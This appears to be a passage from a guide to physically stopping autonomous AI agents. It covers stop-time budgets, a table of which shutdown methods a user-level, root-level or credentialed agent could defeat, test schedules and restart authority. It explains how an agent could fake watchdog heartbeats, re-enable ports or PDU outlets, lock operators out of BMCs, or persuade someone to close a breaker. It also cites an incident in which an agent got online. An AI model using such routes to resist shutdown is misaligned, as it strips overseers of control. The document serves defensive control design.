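The table estimates how long a stop takes and how much an agent could do in the meantime, assuming it takes two actions a second. Real rates vary widely, and an owner can get a better figure by counting the commands in an agent's log.

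| Step | Home: owner presses the button | Home: supervisor stops signing | Rack: BMCs work | Rack: only the breaker works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 300 s | 15 s | 720 s | 720 s |
| Decision | 60 s | 0 s | 600 s | 600 s |
| Transmission | 2 s | 60 s | 2 s | 120 s |
| Switching | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Confirmation | 5 s | 1 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| Total | 367.5 s | 76.5 s | 1,347 s | 1,450.5 s |
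| Actions before the power goes off | 725 | 151 | 2,654 | 2,881 |

For the red button, the power goes off after 300 + 60 + 2 + 0.5 = 362.5 seconds, in which an agent taking two actions a second takes 725 actions. Confirmation adds no actions if the stop worked, because the computer is already off. The 300 seconds is based on an owner who checks the agent every ten minutes and so notices a problem after five on average. The 120 seconds is the walk to the breaker. Having the colleague wait for both remote attempts to fail before setting off would add about 40 seconds, or 80 actions.

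Detection and decision account for 98% of the total when the owner presses the button or the BMCs work, and 91% when someone has to walk to the breaker. Deciding 30 seconds sooner would prevent 60 actions. Faster hardware would barely help. Rockwell Automation lists a small contactor that opens in 8 to 12 milliseconds, but fitting it would prevent less than a twentieth of one action.

The rack's detection time comes from OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to the outside chatbot. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. People's trust in the automatic stop may have caused part of the two-and-a-half-hour delay that followed, which is a good reason to test one before relying on it.

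A default rule to stop the agent when staff are still unsure can limit the time they spend deciding. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An agent can take 7,200 actions in the hour these two steps allow, so the rack design gives staff ten minutes to decide.

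Better detection costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. The home supervisor's connection count costs almost nothing and needs no human decision, which is why that column is so much shorter. If the supervisor also sent a stop order over its cable, the agent could take about 31 actions instead of 151. But the 15 seconds start only when the count passes its limit. A router can't inspect what an agent does inside an encrypted connection, so an agent deleting email over one connection might never trigger the rule.

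### Which stops work against which agent

The table assumes that the owner has set up each mechanism as described above. A credentialed agent has root access and the operator's passwords, but not the physical keys.

| Mechanism | User-level agent | Root-level agent | Credentialed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message in a chat | Unreliable: the agent may be able to edit its own program | Unreliable, for the same reason | Unreliable, for the same reason |
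| Watchdog timer on the host | Works only if the software that sends the heartbeats fails | Fails: root can keep sending heartbeats | Fails, for the same reason |
| Long press of the power button | Works: a circuit cuts the power | Usually works, if the firmware has locked the settings | The same on a desktop; on some servers, a BMC login can disable the button |
| Disabling the switch port | Cuts the network, but local programs continue | The same, if the host has no other connection | Fails: the agent can turn the port back on |
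| Expiring permission | Works: the agent can't forge a signature | Works: the microcontroller is outside the host | Works if the signing key stays on a supervisor that accepts no remote logins |
| BMC power-off | Works: the agent has no access to the BMC | Works only if the BMC rejects the host's commands | Fails: the agent can lock the operator out or restart the server |
| Switched PDU | Works: the agent has no login | Works if the host can't reach the PDU's network | Fails: the agent can turn the outlets back on |
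| Red button and contactor | Works: no software is involved | Works | Works |
| Hand-operated breaker | Works: no software is involved | Works | Works, unless the agent persuades someone to close it |

An agent with stolen passwords can disable both of the rack's remote shutdown methods at once. An operator who suspects that an agent has the passwords should go straight to the breaker, since each failed command gives the agent more time.

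### The test schedule

The owner should run each test when installing the equipment, after any change to the wiring or firmware, and then at the intervals below. For most tests, the computer or server can sit in its firmware menu, where it draws power but has no files open. At least once a year, the owner should run a home test while the agent is working on a harmless task.

| What to test | What to do | What to measure outside the host | How often | What counts as failure |
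|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | Press it, then release it | The power meter | Monthly | Any reading above zero after two seconds, or a restart on release |
| Expiring permission | Unplug the supervisor's cable | The time until the meter reads zero | Monthly | More than 65 seconds, or a restart when the cable goes back in |
| Microcontroller's watchdog | Press a test button that freezes its program | The power meter | Every three months | The computer still has power after the watchdog's timeout |
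| Return of mains power | Turn the wall socket off for ten seconds, then on | The power meter | Every three months | The computer starts before anyone turns the key |
| BMC | Send *ForceOff* to each server | Current at both of its outlets | Monthly | More than standby current after 25 seconds |
| PDUs | Unplug one BMC's network cable, then order a stop | Current at both of that server's outlets | Every three months | Any current, or a procedure that keeps waiting for the BMC |
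| Breaker | Open it by hand, with an electrician present | A meter on each feed | Yearly | Any current, light or fan still on |
| The people | Raise an unannounced alarm | The time from the alarm to a confirmed halt | Twice a year | A time over the budget, or nobody on duty who can find the breaker |

Frequent tests won't wear out the contactor. According to *TeSys D contactor*, one in ten should have failed dangerously by 1,369,863 operations at nominal load, and a daily test would take about 3,750 years to reach that number. Faulty wiring and contacts welded by a surge are more likely problems, and the tests can reveal both.

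If a test fails, the agent stays off until someone has found the cause, even if another switch stopped the machine. The operator should also record every measured time, because a BMC that used to take five seconds and now takes 15 still passes the test even though something has changed.

### Who may stop and who may restart

Anyone in the home or on duty near the rack should be allowed to stop the agent without asking. Restarting it should take more authority. At home, only the owner has the key to the start switch. At the rack, two people should have to agree, and at least one of them should have no deadline that depends on the agent's work. Each puts a padlock on the breaker, so neither can restore power alone.

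A needless stop loses some time and perhaps some unsaved work, but a needless restart gives files, accounts and network access back to an agent that may still be misbehaving. People also know more by the time they consider a restart. They may have stopped the agent after seeing only one strange message, but since then they have had time to read the router's records, inspect the disk and replace the passwords.

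Letting anyone stop the machine makes false alarms, and perhaps mischief, more likely. The designs limit the damage by cutting power only to the agent's machine or rack. If the rack also runs a payroll system, staff will hesitate to cut the power, so the owner should move either the agent or the payroll system elsewhere. A log of who stopped the agent and why is useful, but blaming people for honest mistakes would make them slower to stop it the next time.

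The equipment should enforce the difference between stopping and restarting where it can. Many BMC and PDU accounts that can turn a machine off can also turn it on, so the operator's everyday program should offer only the "off" commands. The restart passwords can stay in a sealed envelope. The agent may be allowed to request a stop, but its messages should never count towards permission to restart.

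### Costs and omissions

The contactor, button, key switch, microcontroller, small power supply, meter and enclosure for the home design might cost $150 to $300 in total. This rough estimate excludes the electrician's fee and assumes the owner has a spare laptop. Holding the contactor closed takes 2.4 watts, or about 21 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs under $5 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. For perhaps $50, an owner could instead buy a ready-made workshop switch that has an emergency stop button and stays off after a power cut. It needs no new mains wiring, but it can't shut the machine down while the owner is away.

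The rack costs much more. A reseller gives a list price of roughly $4,100 for the *APC NetShelter Rack PDU Advanced power distribution unit (PDU) 48 AC outlet(s)*, so a pair costs about $8,200. Many racks already have switched PDUs, so their owners would pay mainly for the breaker, its installation and staff time for tests.

The home design leaves out several protections that a factory machine would have. It has one contactor, so a welded contact would keep the computer running, and the owner would have to pull the plug. The mirror contact would reveal the weld, and the microcontroller should then block another start. The design also cuts power without an orderly shutdown. An owner who trusts the agent enough to wait can shut the computer down normally before pressing the button. A laptop would keep running on its battery, and the contactor does not stop scheduled cloud jobs or copies of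 the agent on other machines. The owner should keep a printed list of the accounts and keys to revoke next to the red button, because the file may be on the computer that has just lost power.
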